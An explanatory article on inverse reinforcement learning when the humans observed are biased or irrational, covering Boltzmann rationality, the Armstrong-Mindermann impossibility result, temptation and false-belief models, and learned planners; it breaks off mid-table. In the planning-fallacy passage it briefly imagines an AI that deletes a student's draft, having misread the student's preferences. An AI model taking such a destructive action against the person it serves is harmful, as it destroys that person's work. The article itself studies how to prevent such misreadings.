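# Modeling Bounded and Irrational Humans in Inverse Reinforcement Learning

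## Why inferring preferences requires an assumption about human error

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) is a branch of machine learning that works out what a person wants from what the person does. In ordinary reinforcement learning, an engineer writes a reward function, which is a rule that gives each outcome or action a number for how desirable it is, and a program learns by trial and error to maximize the total. This works well for chess, where a win counts 1 and a loss −1, but much less well for wiping a table or scrambling an egg, because nobody knows which numbers to write down. IRL, which Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell introduced in 2000, infers the reward function from human behavior instead. The largest published application that Rawat and Rust (2026) know of, described in their *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, used 110 million Google Maps trips to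 estimate how travelers trade off traffic, distance, hills, safety and scenery, and improved route quality by 16 to 24 percent. Economists have estimated preferences from choices with nearly the same mathematics since the 1980s.

Routes are an easy case because drivers mostly take the roads they want to take, but people also act against what they want. Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2016), in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, give the example of someone who smokes every day while wishing to quit and regretting it. Suppose, for illustration, that this person smokes on nine days in ten. The smoker's reward function assigns one number to smoking and another to abstaining. Their policy is the probability of each action in each situation, here 0.9 for smoking and 0.1 for abstaining. The planner is the process that turns the reward function into the policy, and it includes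 the person's biases, false beliefs and limited foresight. An observer sees only the policy, so an IRL method has to assume a planner in order to work backwards to the reward function.

### Running a noisy planner backwards

The usual assumption is Boltzmann rationality, under which people choose better options exponentially more often:

P(a) ∝ exp(β × value of a)

The value of an action is the reward it brings now plus the reward the person expects later. Dividing by the sum over all the options makes the probabilities add up to 1. The rationality coefficient β sets how strongly choices follow reward. At β = 0 the person chooses at random, and as β goes to infinity the person always picks the best option. In between, the person often picks a slightly worse option but rarely a much worse one. With two options and β = 1, a person picks the worse one 48 percent of the time if it is worth 0.1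 less, and less than 1 percent of the time if it is worth 5 less.

With two options the formula is easy to invert. Dividing one probability by the other and taking logarithms gives

ln [P(smoke) / P(abstain)] = β × (value of smoking − value of abstaining)

The smoker's odds of smoking are 9 to 1, and ln 9 is about 2.2, so smoking is worth 2.2 more than abstaining if β = 1 and 1.1 more if β = 2. The behavior determines only the product of β and the difference in value, so the observer has to assume a value for β to infer the strength of the preference. The behavior also doesn't determine the two values themselves, since adding 100 to both would leave the odds unchanged.

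Real data come as a limited run of choices, and there Bayes' rule does the inverting:

P(reward function | behavior) ∝ P(behavior | reward function) × P(reward function)

The last term is the prior, which is how plausible each reward function seemed before any behavior was observed. The middle term comes from the assumed planner. For example, one candidate reward function might value smoking 1 more than abstaining, and another might value it 1 less. With β = 1, the smoker smokes on 73 percent of days under the first candidate and 27 percent under the second. If the two have equal priors, observing smoking on nine days out of ten favors the first by a factor of e⁸, or roughly 3,000 to 1. A hundred days at the same rate favor it by e⁸⁰.

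These results do not reflect the smoker's wish to quit. For any positive β, the formula gives the more valued of two options a probability above one half, so a person who smokes on nine days in ten must, under this model, prefer smoking. Changing β changes the size of the inferred preference but not its direction. The fitted model still predicts the smoker's days very well, but as Evans and colleagues point out, a model can predict well and still be wrong about what someone values. Skalse and Abate (2025), in *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting*, note that a wrong reward function is acceptable in a system built to imitate people, as long as it helps the imitation. A system built to serve the smoker's preferences needs the correct reward function, because the one inferred here would lead it to keep the smoker supplied with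 cigarettes.

### Noise and systematic error

The calculation goes wrong because it treats every mistake as noise. Noise makes a person choose the worse option occasionally, but they still choose the better one more often, so an observer who sees enough choices ranks the options correctly. A systematic error biases the choice in the same direction whenever the situation recurs. The smoker's craving returns each morning, perhaps because immediate rewards get too much weight (the next section models this as hyperbolic discounting), and each cigarette makes a Boltzmann observer more certain of the wrong conclusion.

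*On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra and colleagues, 2019) gives an example that doesn't involve temptation. A graduate student starts a paper a month before the deadline, expects it to take two weeks, and misses the deadline anyway. Most people would recognize the planning fallacy, the tendency to underestimate how long one's own work will take. An observer who allows only for noise cannot tell that student from one who overestimated the work and wanted to finish even later. An observer who assumes the wrong bias can also go wrong. If they attribute the late nights to a weakness for short-term rewards, they might conclude that the student enjoys them. Shah and colleagues imagine an AI system that deletes the draft so that the student can enjoy writing it again.

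Misreading errors of this kind as preferences usually doesn't cause a bad fit, because the reward function can be adjusted to account for them. *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning* (2025) studies simulated agents with limited attention in a setting with cones, parked cars and patches of ice. Standard IRL assumes that an agent notices everything, so to let it account for the behavior, the researchers allowed it to add a reward bonus for visiting ice and a separate one for ice between cones. With these bonuses, an agent that fails to notice the ice can appear to like it.

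Paul Christiano's essay *The easy goal inference problem is still hard* (2015) argued that an AI system meant to do better than the people it learns from must know which parts of their behavior to keep and which to discard. Greater predictive accuracy does not help with this, since a perfect model of the smoker would reproduce the smoking too. "The error model isn't an afterthought — it's the main affair," he wrote. He considered the problem wide open even for an observer with unlimited computing power and a complete table of what a person would do after any sequence of observations, who needed only a reasonable approximation to what that person wants.

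### The impossibility result

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, turned that worry into a theorem. They too give the observer perfect knowledge of the person's policy and surroundings. They define a planner as any function that takes in a reward function and returns a policy. A planner and a reward function together explain a person if the planner, given that reward function, returns the person's policy. The theorem is that for every policy and every reward function, some planner returns that policy when given that reward function. The proof takes one line, because a planner can ignore its input and always return the observed policy. For example, a planner that always returns "smoke on nine days in ten" fits a smoker's behavior whether the smoker loves cigarettes, loathes them or does not care.

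The same problem can arise when the planner does respond to reward. A perfect maximizer of some reward function behaves like a perfect minimizer of the opposite one, because the two minus signs cancel. Similarly, the smoker's choices fit β = −1, which describes someone who picks worse options more often, if smoking has the lower reward. All the explanations below predict smoking on nine days in ten.

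| Planner | Reward function | What a helpful system would do |
|---|---|---|
| Boltzmann-rational, β = 1 | Smoking worth 2.2 more | Supply cigarettes |
| Boltzmann-rational, β = 1, but craving adds 4.4 to the value of smoking at the moment of choice | Abstaining worth 2.2 more | Help the smoker quit |
| Reversed, β = −1 | Abstaining worth 2.2 more | Help the smoker quit |
| Ignores reward and smokes on nine days in ten | Any at all | Nothing follows |

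The reversed planner, which assumes that people do the opposite of what they want, implies that the smoker doesn't want to smoke. Applied to the rest of the smoker's life, it also implies that they want to be cold, hungry and run over. Most people would explain the smoking by a craving instead, but nothing in the smoking record favors that explanation.

The possible damage is large, as measured by regret, the gap between the best achievable total reward and the total actually achieved. Armstrong and Mindermann use a theorem by Tom Everitt and co-authors to show that, whatever a system does on the person's behalf, there is some reward function that has not been ruled out under which its regret is at least half the maximum possible.

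When the planner is unknown, observing more behavior does not narrow down the possible explanations of it. Even if the planner is known, many reward functions can produce the same behavior in one environment, but Rawat and Rust cite a proof that watching the same agent in two sufficiently different environments can then determine the reward function up to a constant. Without a known planner, the proof does not apply. The observer may follow the smoker to the office, to parties and through a rise in tobacco tax, but a planner that ignores reward can reproduce everything the smoker does. Shah and colleagues consider also requiring that people plan in the same way across similar situations. This rules out some of the odd explanations, but not the one in which the person perfectly minimizes the opposite reward, because that planner is reversed in the same way everywhere.

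Asking the smoker does not remove the need for an assumption, because talking is behavior too. Armstrong (2020), in *Learning human preferences*, points out that an algorithm can treat everything people say and write, including psychology textbooks, as more behavior, much as a listener may treat a dishonest politician's speech as a tactic rather than as information. "I want to quit" is evidence about the reward function only if the observer already assumes that such sentences tend to report what the speaker wants. Armstrong leaves open whether a few labeled examples of what counts as a bias would be enough for an algorithm to learn preferences from the rest of the human record, or whether preferences and biases are too tangled for a few examples to separate.

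### Why simplicity does not settle it

Endlessly many theories fit any set of data, and scientists usually prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann's second result is that simplicity does little to rule out degenerate explanations of behavior. They measure the complexity of an explanation by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. Take the simplest pair of planner and reward function that fits the smoker. Applying the planner to the reward function produces the policy, so a program for the policy need be hardly longer than a program for the pair. A few more lines then turn the policy into a degenerate pair. One such pair combines a planner that follows the policy regardless of reward with a reward of zero for everything. Another combines a planner that chooses the highest immediate reward with a reward function that gives 1 for doing whatever the policy does. In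 any reasonable programming language, these degenerate pairs are nearly as simple as the simplest possible explanation. Reversing both the planner and the reward function of the true explanation adds little more than two minus signs to its program. Counting a program's running time as well as its length changes these results little.

The remaining claim, which the paper argues for but does not prove, is that the true explanation is much more complex than the empty ones. The paper reasons that an accurate account of human bias must include many details, such as why an irrelevant number affects what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine, and that people disagree, across cultures and from one day to the next, about what counts as irrational. This is the weakest part of the argument. A true explanation can be very complex and still be the shortest way to generate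 an equally complex policy. If the brain contains something like wants and something like biases, the shortest program might use them. Similarly, physicists could replace any set of laws and starting conditions with a bare list of events, but they still value simplicity.

However, the objection does not rule out the reversed explanation. Each additional bit of program length halves an explanation's prior probability, so the few bits needed to encode two minus signs are the only protection against believing the exact opposite of the truth. The shortest account of a brain also might not describe wants in the ordinary sense. Christiano guesses that a principled answer to what the brain optimizes would be something like reproductive success.

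People infer each other's wishes and weaknesses, and often agree, so they must be relying on something beyond behavior and a preference for simple explanations. Armstrong and Mindermann call this a normative assumption, meaning a belief about which rewards are likely, or about what counts as roughly rational, that cannot be learned from observation alone. Nine years later, Rawat and Rust also conclude that the inference needs strong prior assumptions about rewards and beliefs, and they find relatively little work on people who reason imperfectly.

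The proposals in the following sections make different assumptions about human error. Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman specify a family of biases in advance, consisting of false beliefs and temptation, and use the data to select among them. Siddharth Reddy, Anca Dragan and Sergey Levine begin with tasks whose goal the observer already knows, so that a person's failures on them give evidence about how that person plans. Hong Jun Jeon, Smitha Milli and Dragan keep the Boltzmann model, in which choices are near-rational but noisy, and apply it to every kind of feedback a person might give.

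## Modeling false beliefs and temptation (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2016)

Evans and colleagues replace the single noisy planner with a family of planners. Each planner has settings for how steeply the person discounts the future and whether they foresee the effects of that discounting, and a set of probabilities representing their beliefs about the world. Choices are still Boltzmann-noisy. The observer infers the settings, beliefs and reward function together from behavior, so smoking a cigarette or taking a wasted walk can be evidence of temptation or a false belief as well as of a preference.

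### How a tempted person plans

Most IRL work assumes exponential discounting, which multiplies a reward at delay d by γ^d, where γ is a constant between 0 and 1. Each extra day shrinks a reward by the same proportion, so a person's preference between two future rewards doesn't change as they get closer. Hyperbolic discounting multiplies the reward by 1/(1 + kd), where k sets the steepness. With k = 1 and delays in days, $100 now is worth more than $110 tomorrow, which is discounted to $55. But $110 in 31 days (worth $3.44) is worth more than $100 in 30 days ($3.23). So the person plans to wait for the $110, but takes the $100 when day 30 arrives.

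A discount formula does not determine how someone plans a series of actions, because the value of a first step depends on what the person expects to do next. The model handles this with a recursion:

value(s, a, d) = R(s, a) / (1 + kd) + average of value(s′, a′, d + 1)

P(a | s, d) ∝ exp(β × value(s, a, d))

Here s is the situation, a is the action, and R is the reward function. The average is over the situations s′ that might come next and the actions a′ the person expects to take there. When the person actually acts, d is 0.

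Naive and sophisticated agents differ only in how they predict their future action a′. A naive agent expects to choose according to P(a′ | s′, d + 1), in which future options are discounted by their delay from today. A sophisticated agent uses P(a′ | s′, 0), because the delay will be zero and the temptation at full strength when it makes that choice.

### A walk past two doughnut shops

The paper's running example is a person walking through a small grid of streets to find lunch. Suppose k = 1, there is no noise, and doughnuts are worth 12. One doughnut shop is 2 steps away. An identical shop is 3 steps along the 5-step route to a vegetarian cafe, which is worth an unknown amount C.

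At the start, the nearer doughnuts are worth 12/3 = 4, the farther ones 12/4 = 3, and the cafe C/6, so a naive walker sets out for the cafe if C is above 24. At the door of the second shop, the doughnuts are worth the full 12 and the cafe, 2 steps away, is worth C/3, so the walker goes in if C is below 36. A naive walker who walks past the first shop and stops at the second must therefore value the cafe at between 24 and 36, or two to three times as much as the doughnuts.

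A sophisticated walker predicts this. If C is 30, a naive walker at the start compares 12/4 = 3 with 30/6 = 5 and expects to walk past the second shop. A sophisticated walker compares the values it will face at the shop, 12 and 30/3 = 10, and expects to go in, so it expects only doughnuts from the short route. If a 6-step detour avoids the shop, the cafe is worth C/7 by that route, which is more than the nearest doughnuts are worth when C is above 28. When C is above 36, the walker can resist the doughnuts and doesn't need the detour.

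| Value of the cafe | Naive walker | Sophisticated walker |
|---|---|---|
| Below 24 | Eats at the first doughnut shop | Eats at the first doughnut shop |
| 24 to 28 | Sets out for the cafe, stops at the second shop | Eats at the first doughnut shop |
| 28 to 36 | Sets out for the cafe, stops at the second shop | Takes the detour to the cafe |
| Above 36 | Walks straight to the cafe | Walks straight to the cafe |

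An observer who assumes exponential discounting has to treat the behavior in the middle rows as noise, because no value of C justifies walking farther for the same doughnuts or taking 6 steps to a cafe that is 5 steps away. The published model is slightly richer than this example because each restaurant gives one reward on arrival and another a step later, so a doughnut can be very attractive up close and still be worth little overall.

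### False beliefs and the joint inference

The model represents a person's beliefs as a probability p(s) for each possible state of the world. After an observation o, the person updates by Bayes' rule:

p(s | o) ∝ p(s) × p(o | s)

The person then averages the value of each action over the states they consider possible, even if they think the true state is unlikely. Someone who is 90 percent sure that a noodle shop is open counts nine tenths of its discounted reward when deciding whether to walk there. If they find it closed, they lower that probability to zero and go on to the cafe. In the paper's grid, the noodle shop lies on the detour, so a sophisticated walker avoiding doughnuts takes the same path as a walker who wrongly expects the noodle shop to be open.

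The observer therefore has to weigh all the explanations together:

P(R, beliefs, type, k, β | actions) ∝ P(actions | R, beliefs, type, k, β) × P(R, beliefs, type, k, β)

The agent's type is non-discounting, naive or sophisticated. Evans and colleagues give every quantity an independent uniform prior over a bounded range, divide the continuous ranges into a grid and compute the posterior exactly. They write each agent as a short program in WebPPL, a programming language for probabilistic models, so they can add a bias by changing a few lines. Their priors also supply the assumption required by the impossibility result, since the family of agents contains no planner that pursues the opposite of its reward function.

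The output is a set of trade-offs between the model's parameters. For the walker who stops at the second doughnut shop, either the noise is very high or the walker is naive and values the cafe somewhat more than doughnuts. For the detour, the cafe's value and k have to rise together. With k = 2, for example, the doughnut shop would tempt anyone who valued the cafe below 60. The observer learns about the noodles' value only if the walker probably thought the noodle shop was open, because otherwise the path is equally likely whatever the noodles are worth.

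### Three experiments with human judges

Evans and colleagues asked whether people draw the same conclusions as the model about these walkers' preferences. The walkers were drawings on a grid, so there was no record of their true preferences to check the model against.

In the first experiment, 120 subjects saw either the naive walk or the sophisticated one. They knew that the walker had accurate information, and they had already watched two walks that suggested a preference for the cafe. They rated four explanations from 1 to 3. On average, they rated giving in to temptation highest for the naive walk and avoiding temptation highest for the sophisticated one, above explanations such as a wish for variety. This is fairly weak evidence about preference inference, because the earlier walks had already suggested the preference and the researchers supplied the explanations.

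In the second experiment, subjects wrote their own explanations, 31 of them for the naive walk and 40 for the sophisticated one, without seeing earlier walks or being told that the walker was well informed. The researchers sorted the answers into categories that match settings in the model, such as a walker who believes the first doughnut shop has less than a 15 percent chance of being open. The three leading explanations for each walk were the same for the subjects and the model, and in both cases false beliefs and plain preferences rated above temptation. The doughnut example shows why temptation rates lower in the model. Temptation produces these paths only if the cafe's value falls in a narrow range, whereas not knowing about the nearer shop explains the naive walk under many different values.

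The third experiment is the most relevant to IRL because the inferred preference differs from the most frequent choice. Fifty subjects watched three walks, of which two ended at a doughnut shop and one took the long detour to the cafe. The model assigned a probability of 0.59 to the walker preferring the cafe, and 54 percent of subjects (±7, at 95 percent confidence) agreed that the walker preferred it. A version of the model without time inconsistency inferred a preference for doughnuts and treated the detour as noise.

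That interval runs from 47 to 61 percent, so it includes an even split. If each subject gave a single yes-or-no answer, the usual formula would make it about twice as wide. The result shows that people don't simply count visits, but it is weak evidence that they favor the cafe. The model's 0.59 depends on its priors, and would be higher if they gave high noise a lower probability. Even if the model agreed with human judges, both could be wrong, because people may misread one another in the same way the model does. Evans and colleagues list a better standard for testing the model among their priorities for further work.

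### What unlimited observation leaves open

More walks would narrow the ranges, but Skalse and Abate prove that some ambiguity would remain even if the observer knew the discount function, the noise level and the surroundings, and saw the complete policy. In their gym example, buying a membership brings a reward of −1, exercising −16, enjoying the benefits 30, and going home 0, with k = 1. From the front door, the full plan is worth −1 − 16/2 + 30/3 = 1, which is better than going home. Once the person has bought the membership, exercising is worth −16 + 30/2 = −1, so they would do better to go home.

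This person's behavior depends on how they deal with the conflict. A resolute agent sticks to the original plan and exercises. A naive agent buys the membership but then goes home instead of exercising. A sophisticated agent foresees going home and so never buys the membership. Adding Boltzmann noise to each agent gives the paper's three behavioral models, called Boltzmann-resolute, Boltzmann-naive and Boltzmann-sophisticated. The paper leaves open which model fits people best.

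As with the smoker's odds, a change to the reward function leaves behavior the same if it shifts the values of all available actions equally. This does little harm under exponential discounting because the best policy also stays the same, but under hyperbolic discounting the best policy can change. Suppose a second naive customer likes owning a membership, mildly dislikes exercise and gets nothing from being fit.

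| | First customer | Second customer |
|---|---|---|
| Reward for buying | −1 | 1 |
| Reward for exercising | −16 | −1 |
| Reward for the benefits | 30 | 0 |
| Value of buying, seen from the front door | 1 | 1 |
| Value of exercising, once a member | −1 | −1 |
| Best plan under exponential discounting, γ = 0.9 | Buy and exercise | Buy and go home |

The two customers behave identically at any level of noise. A helpful system should get the first one onto the treadmill and leave the second alone, but it can't tell them apart by watching them at this gym.

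The theorem holds for all three behavioral models in environments with finitely many situations and actions, where every episode ends within a fixed number of steps and the agent's choices affect the chance of reaching at least one later situation. For any true reward function, some other reward function produces the same behavior but has different optimal policies under exponential discounting at rate γ, unless the agent's discounting over the first step equals γ. With k = 1, the first step halves a reward, so the theorem applies to every γ except 0.5. A companion theorem requires only that the agent's discounting is not exponential over the possible length of an episode, but it guarantees this ambiguity in some environment rather than in all of them.

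"Optimal" here means optimal for an exponential discounter. A hyperbolic discounter has no single best policy, since the person wants different things at the front door and in the changing room. Someone has to decide whether to satisfy one of these preferences or use a separate standard. Skalse and Abate use exponential discounting as that standard, while Evans and colleagues treat the undiscounted rewards as the person's real preferences.

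In the proof, any step can carry a reward, including buying a membership card. Evans and colleagues assign rewards only to the restaurants, an assumption that rules out many such rival explanations. The proof also considers only one environment at a time. If the benefits of exercise arrived at the same time as the effort, the first customer would exercise for a total of 14 and the second still would not. Varying the delays might therefore distinguish people who behave identically at one gym, provided the observer has the right model of how they discount.

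### Limits on planning, attention and memory

People also depart from rational planning in ways other than temptation and false belief. Later researchers have built planners with some of these other limits, but few infer the planner's goals at the same time.

Jacob, Gupta and Andreas (2023), in *Modeling Boundedly Rational Agents with Latent Inference Budgets*, model limited computation. In the Boltzmann formula, the odds of an action depend on how good it is but not on how hard it is to find. Someone may prefer one exit from a maze and still head for another when the route to the first is harder to work out, even if it is no longer. The method uses planning algorithms that can stop at any point and still return an answer. The researchers run such an algorithm once, record the choice it would make at each stopping point, and infer how long the person planned:

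P(a | s) = sum over budgets b of P(b) × P(a | s, R, b)

According to MIT News' *To build a better AI helper, start by modeling the irrational behavior*, the idea came from studies of chess players, who think less before simple moves.

Only the maze test involves inferring a reward function, and its five agents were simulated. The model recovered their planning depths almost perfectly and predicted 44 percent of their next moves, compared with 20 percent for a Boltzmann model. The paper attributes the remaining errors to wrongly inferred rewards, even though the model had estimated planning depth well. The agents also chose partly at random, which limits how accurately any model could predict their moves.

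The other two tests used human data. In a game where a speaker describes one of three color patches to a listener, the task was to infer which patch the speaker meant. With players grouped by skill, the new model was right 84.0 percent of the time and the Boltzmann version 83.9 percent. With rounds grouped by difficulty, the new model did slightly worse than the Boltzmann version, at 82.7 percent against 83.5. For chess, Jacob and colleagues assumed that players want to win. Their model predicted about 44.2 percent of moves, barely more than a rival search model, but the inferred budgets rose with the player's rating and the time allowed per move, as one would expect.

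*Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning* models which objects a driver notices. The driver forms a simplified picture of the road, balancing the quality of the plan against the number of objects to keep in mind, with an added bias toward or away from each kind of object. The method assumes the driver's reward function is known and infers only the biases. In a grid world with 1,000 simulated drivers, it recovered biases about ice and traffic cones well, but those about parked cars less well. The penalty for hitting a parked car is so large that even a driver inclined to ignore parked cars usually pays attention to them, which hides the bias.

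The same study shows that a poor fit can sometimes reveal that the assumed planner is wrong. Even with extra rewards for visiting ice, standard IRL could not reproduce one inattentive driver's behavior. The driver crossed two ice patches about equally often, but the fitted policy mostly avoided the second and sometimes failed to reach the goal. A larger test used ten traffic scenes recorded by Waymo, the self-driving car company. The surrounding cars followed their recorded paths, but a neural network drove the car under study, so the method has not yet inferred a human driver's attention.

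In *More Than Irrational*, Zhu, Katt and Kaski (2026) model forgetting. Their simulated user has to look at an object in one room of a maze and then walk to the matching exit. At every step, the user has a fixed chance of forgetting each remembered sighting of the object, and does the best they can with the memories that remain. When that chance is 40 percent, the user stays to look several times, and at 70 percent, the user goes back to check again. With no memory, the user guesses without looking. An observer who assumed perfect memory might mistake the return trips for noise or for a preference for the room.

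The inference method keeps many candidate forgetting rates, simulates possible memories for each, and gives more weight to those that predict the user's next action. After 100 steps, its estimate was off by an average of about 0.009 on a scale from 0 to 1. A simulated assistant then learned to remind moderately forgetful users of what they had seen and to tell the most forgetful ones where to go. However, the method was given the reward function, the maze layout and the form of forgetting, and the users were simulated with the same model that the method used to interpret their actions. Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that real memory is probably more complicated.

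In some settings, an observer can infer a person's goals and limits together. Rawat and Rust describe a method by William Hoiles and co-authors, applied to YouTube comments, that estimates both what people want and how hard they find it to acquire information. Inexperience is another limit, and it changes while the observer watches. In *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026) study how to infer the reward function of someone who is still learning to act well. They prove guarantees for some inference methods and show that in other cases no guarantee is possible.

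## Learning a person's mistaken beliefs from tasks with known goals (Reddy, Dragan and Levine, 2018)

Evans and colleagues' walker could be wrong about which shops were open. People can also be wrong about what their own actions do. Suppose someone drives a cart on a track with a charger at each end. Pressing the left button sends the cart to the left charger, and pressing the right button sends it to the right one, but the driver believes the buttons are swapped. The right charger is worth 2 more to them, so with β = 1 they press the left button 88 percent of the time. Standard IRL assumes that the driver knows what the buttons do. The odds of a left press are 7.4 to 1, and ln 7.4 is about 2, so it infers that the left charger is worth 2 more, when the driver actually prefers the right one by that amount.

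Now the observer asks the driver to go to the right charger, and assumes that reaching it is worth 2 more to them. If the driver presses left on nine of ten tries, those presses are e¹⁶, or about nine million, times more likely if the driver believes the buttons are swapped than if their belief is correct. The observer can then correctly interpret the earlier presses as attempts to reach the right charger.

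Reddy, Dragan and Levine (2018), in *Where Do You Think You're Going?*, turn this idea into an algorithm that estimates a person's internal dynamics, meaning what the person believes actions will do. The algorithm requires that people act nearly optimally given those beliefs, that the beliefs stay fixed, and that the observer knows the real dynamics. A real driver would soon notice the swapped buttons, but some mistakes last longer. They cite a classic psychology study in which people judging the paths of moving objects tended to ignore or underestimate inertia.

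### Inverse soft Q-learning

Engineers usually learn dynamics by recording each action and what followed it. That would give the real dynamics here, because nobody can record what the driver expected to happen. Reddy and colleagues instead work backwards from the person's choices, using a standard model of noisy planning:

Q(s, a) = average over s′ of [R(s, a, s′) + γV(s′)]

V(s) = ln Σ exp(Q(s, a))

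P(a | s) = exp(Q(s, a)) / Σ exp(Q(s, a))

The first line, the soft Bellman equation, sets the value Q of an action to its immediate reward plus the discounted value V of the next situation s′. V is a smoothed version of the value of the best available action. If two actions are worth 5 and 0, for example, V is 5.007. The last line is the Boltzmann formula with β = 1.

Beliefs enter through the average in the first line, which depends on T(s′ | s, a), the probability that the person gives to s′ after taking action a. Standard IRL sets T to the real dynamics and solves for R. Inverse soft Q-learning uses training tasks for which R is known and solves for T, by minimizing

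cost = −Σ ln P(a | s) + (ρ/2) Σ δ(s, a)²

The first sum runs over the actions the person took, and it is small when the model gives those actions high probabilities. Alone, it gives no information about beliefs, because the algorithm could assign a high value to whatever the person did. The second sum prevents this by penalizing any nonzero δ, the difference between the two sides of the soft Bellman equation. δ is zero only if the value of the action follows from the known rewards and the supposed beliefs. The constant ρ sets the weight of the penalty. Each task has its own values Q, since the rewards differ, but all the tasks share one T.

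To match the observed presses in the cart example, the left button's Q must be 2 higher than the right button's. The right charger is worth 2 more than the left, so the penalty disappears only if, under T, pressing the left button takes the cart to the right charger.

In a small grid, the algorithm can check the soft Bellman equation for every action in every cell. When positions and speeds are continuous, it can't check every case, so it checks only a sample of situations from random play and assumes that the person expects one definite outcome from each action.

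### Why one task is not enough

With a single training task, many beliefs explain the same behavior. Reddy and colleagues give the example of a person who thinks that every action leads straight to the goal. Such a person would find all actions equally good and press buttons at random. If we instead assume that, in each cell, the person thought only the button they pressed would jump straight to the goal, we can explain anyone's behavior. That makes this belief as uninformative as a planner that ignores reward.

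Adding tasks with other goals rules out the belief that the button jumps straight to the goal. If someone in the corner of a grid presses the same button on the way to two different cells, they can't be sure that it jumps straight to both, but they can consistently believe that it moves them one step closer to both.

The other remedy is what Reddy and colleagues call an action intent prior, which limits the beliefs that the algorithm considers:

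T(s′ | s, a) = Σ over b of T_real(s′ | s, b) × f(b | s, a)

Here f(b | s, a) is the probability that a person who presses a expects the effect that b really has. For the cart driver, f(right | left) = 1. Under this prior, people can confuse one button with another, but they can't expect a result that no button produces, such as a jump across the grid. The prior also excludes some mistakes that people do make, such as expecting a car to stop dead on ice when none of the controls can do that.

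Reddy and colleagues tested both remedies on simulated users of a 7-by-7 grid. Any of the 49 cells could be the target, and each target had 1,000 demonstrations. The estimated beliefs became more accurate as the number of training targets grew. The prior helped when a user had confused the four direction buttons in the same way everywhere, but had mixed effects when the confusion varied from cell to cell. In a continuous version of the task, a simulated user thought the arrow keys set an object's speed directly. The keys actually accelerated the object, so the user kept overshooting the target. The algorithm recovered the user's belief that there was no inertia.

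### Inferring rewards from a confused user

The experiment most relevant to IRL used the same grid and a simulated user with the direction buttons scrambled. Reddy and colleagues first estimated the user's internal dynamics from tasks with known targets, then used those dynamics in a standard IRL algorithm to infer rewards on new tasks. They scored each inferred reward function by how much true reward a policy optimized for it would collect. Standard IRL recovered accurate rewards with the estimated dynamics, but failed under the assumption that the user knew the real ones.

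They also compared their method with a variant of SERD, which Herman, Gindele and colleagues (2016) introduced in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Simultaneous Estimation of Rewards and Dynamics*, mainly to learn from fewer demonstrations. In Herman and colleagues' test, a simulated traveler crossed terrain taken from satellite images, where a move succeeded 80 percent of the time in the open and 30 percent of the time in forest. If the traveler goes around a forest, that is evidence that the forest is hard to cross, even if nobody sees them try. SERD uses that evidence to improve its estimates of the dynamics and the rewards together. Its equations allow the traveler's beliefs to differ from reality, but Herman and colleagues set the two equal in their experiments.

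Reddy and colleagues tested a variant that dropped that restriction and inferred the scrambled beliefs and the rewards at the same time. It did better than a random policy but much worse than their own method. Only their method was given data of the user pursuing known targets, though, so the gap probably reflects the value of those tasks more than any difference between the algorithms. Reddy and colleagues note that their own algorithm can in principle run without known rewards, but that it then usually fails to find the right dynamics.

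### Twelve people playing Lunar Lander

Simulated users have whatever false beliefs the researchers give them, so Reddy and colleagues recruited 12 people to test whether real people's errors fit the model. They played Lunar Lander, a video game in which the player fires a main engine and two side thrusters to land a spacecraft between two flags. The flags could be in any of nine places, giving nine training tasks. Each player practiced for 9 to 18 rounds, then played 45 rounds alone and 45 with assistance, in an order that varied between players.

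The players crashed often, as if they underestimated gravity. The algorithm found that their choices were best explained by a game speed slower than the real one, which would make forces weaker and motion gentler. For each button press, the assistance program used this estimate to predict where the spacecraft would have gone next in the slower game, then took the action that would bring about the most similar result in the real one.

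Assisted players landed successfully more often and crashed less often. The paper plots each player's rates but does not report averages. Its tests give F(1, 11) = 109.58 for successes and 126.33 for crashes, with p < 0.0001 for both. With 12 players, this means the average change in each rate was about three times its standard deviation across players, so the benefit was very consistent. The spacecraft moved 30 percent more slowly on average, and players went from 18 actions per minute to 84, which helped them keep it stable. Players' agreement that their intended actions were carried out rose from 2.75 to 5.25 on a seven-point scale.

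Reddy and colleagues argue that because the assistance worked, we can have some confidence in the estimated beliefs, which nobody can check directly. This evidence is limited because a slower spacecraft is easier to land whatever the player believes. An unassisted player takes 18 actions per minute, or about one every three seconds, and someone that slow could understand gravity perfectly and still fire the engine too late. The study did not test a program that slowed the spacecraft without using a model of the player's beliefs.

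Other programs have helped people at the same game without such a model. *Building Assistive Sensorimotor Interfaces through Human-in-the-Loop Machine Learning* (Reddy, 2022) describes one that learns from human feedback to adjust the player's actions, with minimal assumptions about how the player behaves. Its 12 players rated its help in avoiding crashes 6.17 out of 7 on average. In *Shared Autonomy with IDA* (2024), eight players landed at the goal 14 percent of the time alone and 68.2 percent of the time with a copilot program.

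The Lunar Lander study also did not test whether the method recovers human preferences. The assistance needed only the player's next intended position, and the researchers never inferred a reward function from a person's play and checked it. The estimated beliefs were also simple. The game's physics has seven adjustable parameters, the most in any of the study's continuous tasks, and Reddy and colleagues found that game speed mattered far more than the other six. They write that estimating more parameters would require better ways of ruling out spurious explanations.

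### Learning the whole planner

Reddy and colleagues attribute every systematic error to false beliefs about what actions do, whereas Shah and colleagues tried to avoid assuming a particular type of error. Shah's group trained a neural network to act as the planner. Its layers imitate value iteration, which computes the value of each square by repeatedly updating it from its neighbors, but training can change the procedure to reproduce someone's biases. After training, they hold the network fixed and infer the reward function by adjusting it until the network's output matches the observed policy.

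The demonstrations came from 12 kinds of simulated agent moving around random 14-by-14 grids. Six were an optimal agent, a naive and a sophisticated hyperbolic discounter, a myopic agent that planned only a few steps ahead, and two agents that were over- or underconfident that their moves would succeed. The other six were the same agents with Boltzmann noise added. For each kind, the network learned the planner from 7,000 demonstrations with known rewards, and the researchers then inferred the rewards behind another 1,000. An alternative version used no known rewards. It started with a network trained to imitate an optimal agent, then adjusted the planner and the rewards together to fit all 8,000 demonstrations.

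The table gives the true reward collected by planning with the inferred reward function, as a percentage of the maximum.

| Planner used for the inference | Six agents without noise | Six agents with noise | All twelve |
|---|---|---|---|
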